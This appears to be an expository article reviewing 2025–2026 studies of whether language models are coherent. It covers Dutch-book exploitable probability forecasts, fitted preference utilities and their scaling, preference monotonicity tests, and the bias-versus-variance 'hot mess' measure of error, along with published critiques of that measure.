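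Andrews and Sarkar provide a test, although they didn't design it as one. They gave 15 language models the past 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 ranges, using a separate session for each. They then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. If tickets pay $1 and are priced at these probabilities, buying a third of a ticket on each range and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range earns (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

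The guaranteed profit from these bets averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Finding the bets takes very little computation, so easily exploited flaws do persist. One likely reason is that nobody bets against the models during training, so training penalizes a flaw only as much as it lowers the training score. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the bettor's profit as a penalty on incoherent probabilities. Training with this penalty would do much of the computation needed to fix incoherence in advance, so the model wouldn't have to check its answers each time.

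The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But their average squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100. Asking about two stocks together increased the guaranteed profit, and adding irrelevant details to the prompt could multiply it by ten. A model can therefore look coherent on a simple set of questions and much less coherent on a richer one.

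### Stated preferences and scale

The best-known evidence that language models become more coherent with scale concerns preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they preferred. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit

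probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This formula predicted choices better for larger models. The share of triples that formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would give 25%. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models grew. When asked open questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

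The order of the options complicates these results. GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car and a car over $1,000, but when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent between the options, and they average over both orders. The example supports their interpretation, but averaging also removes a bias toward the first option that would affect the model's choices in practice, where each question usually comes in only one order.

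Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of 100 of the outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. As the versions improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them. In an example from a summary of the paper, GLM-4.5 compared ten minutes of human happiness with saving an alligator, and twice became less likely to choose the happiness when it became more intense.

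Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never fell, although the models ordered two versions from the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not consistently do better, but letting a model reason before answering usually helped.

| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
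| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The gains from reasoning fit the idea that consistency takes computation, though GLM-4.5 is an exception. The measure is very strict. If each of a curve's six steps independently had about an 8% chance of a fall, only 59.5% of curves would pass. A flat curve also passes, so a model can score well without responding to the differences between versions. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and unusually flat curves, so its score may overstate how well it tracks those differences. The results weaken the claim that coherence grows with scale, but they don't show that the models' preferences are mostly noise.

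Other studies also find that coherence depends on the test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' investment choices rarely formed cycles but changed with economically irrelevant features of the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models to judge what a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce their answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so their answers are weaker evidence about their own.

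A model can also state consistent preferences without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven models. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the work, reports that the researchers then told the models that winning a writing competition would fund an outcome the models had ranked high or low. The prospect of a preferred outcome did not improve the writing on any of four tasks, though urging the models to try harder did. The models may have recognised the scenario as fictional, although harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did lower the quality of the writing. A money pump needs an agent that gives something up to get what it prefers, so someone who exploits a cycle in such preferences might get only inconsistent answers.

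### Variance of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes between attempts:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question.

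Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, at similar accuracy. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In a separate test, where small transformers learned to imitate an optimisation algorithm, the larger ones reduced bias faster than variance. Asking for more reasoning slightly lowered error-incoherence in most models. Averaging several attempts also lowered it, because averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged.

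In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He also objects to the measure itself, because a model that almost never errs gets a high incoherence score if its few errors are random, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. A respondent writing on behalf of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of length may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

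Variance and Dutch-book incoherence can occur separately. A model that gives 30% to rain and 30% to no rain in every session has no variance, but anyone who buys a ticket paying $1 on each outcome at those prices gains 40 cents for certain. A model that gives rain 40% in half its sessions and 60% in the rest, and always gives no rain the remainder, is coherent within each session, but a bettor can still profit by buying in one session and selling in another. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, so some of the profit they measured may come from variation between sessions rather than from stable contradictions in a model's predictions.
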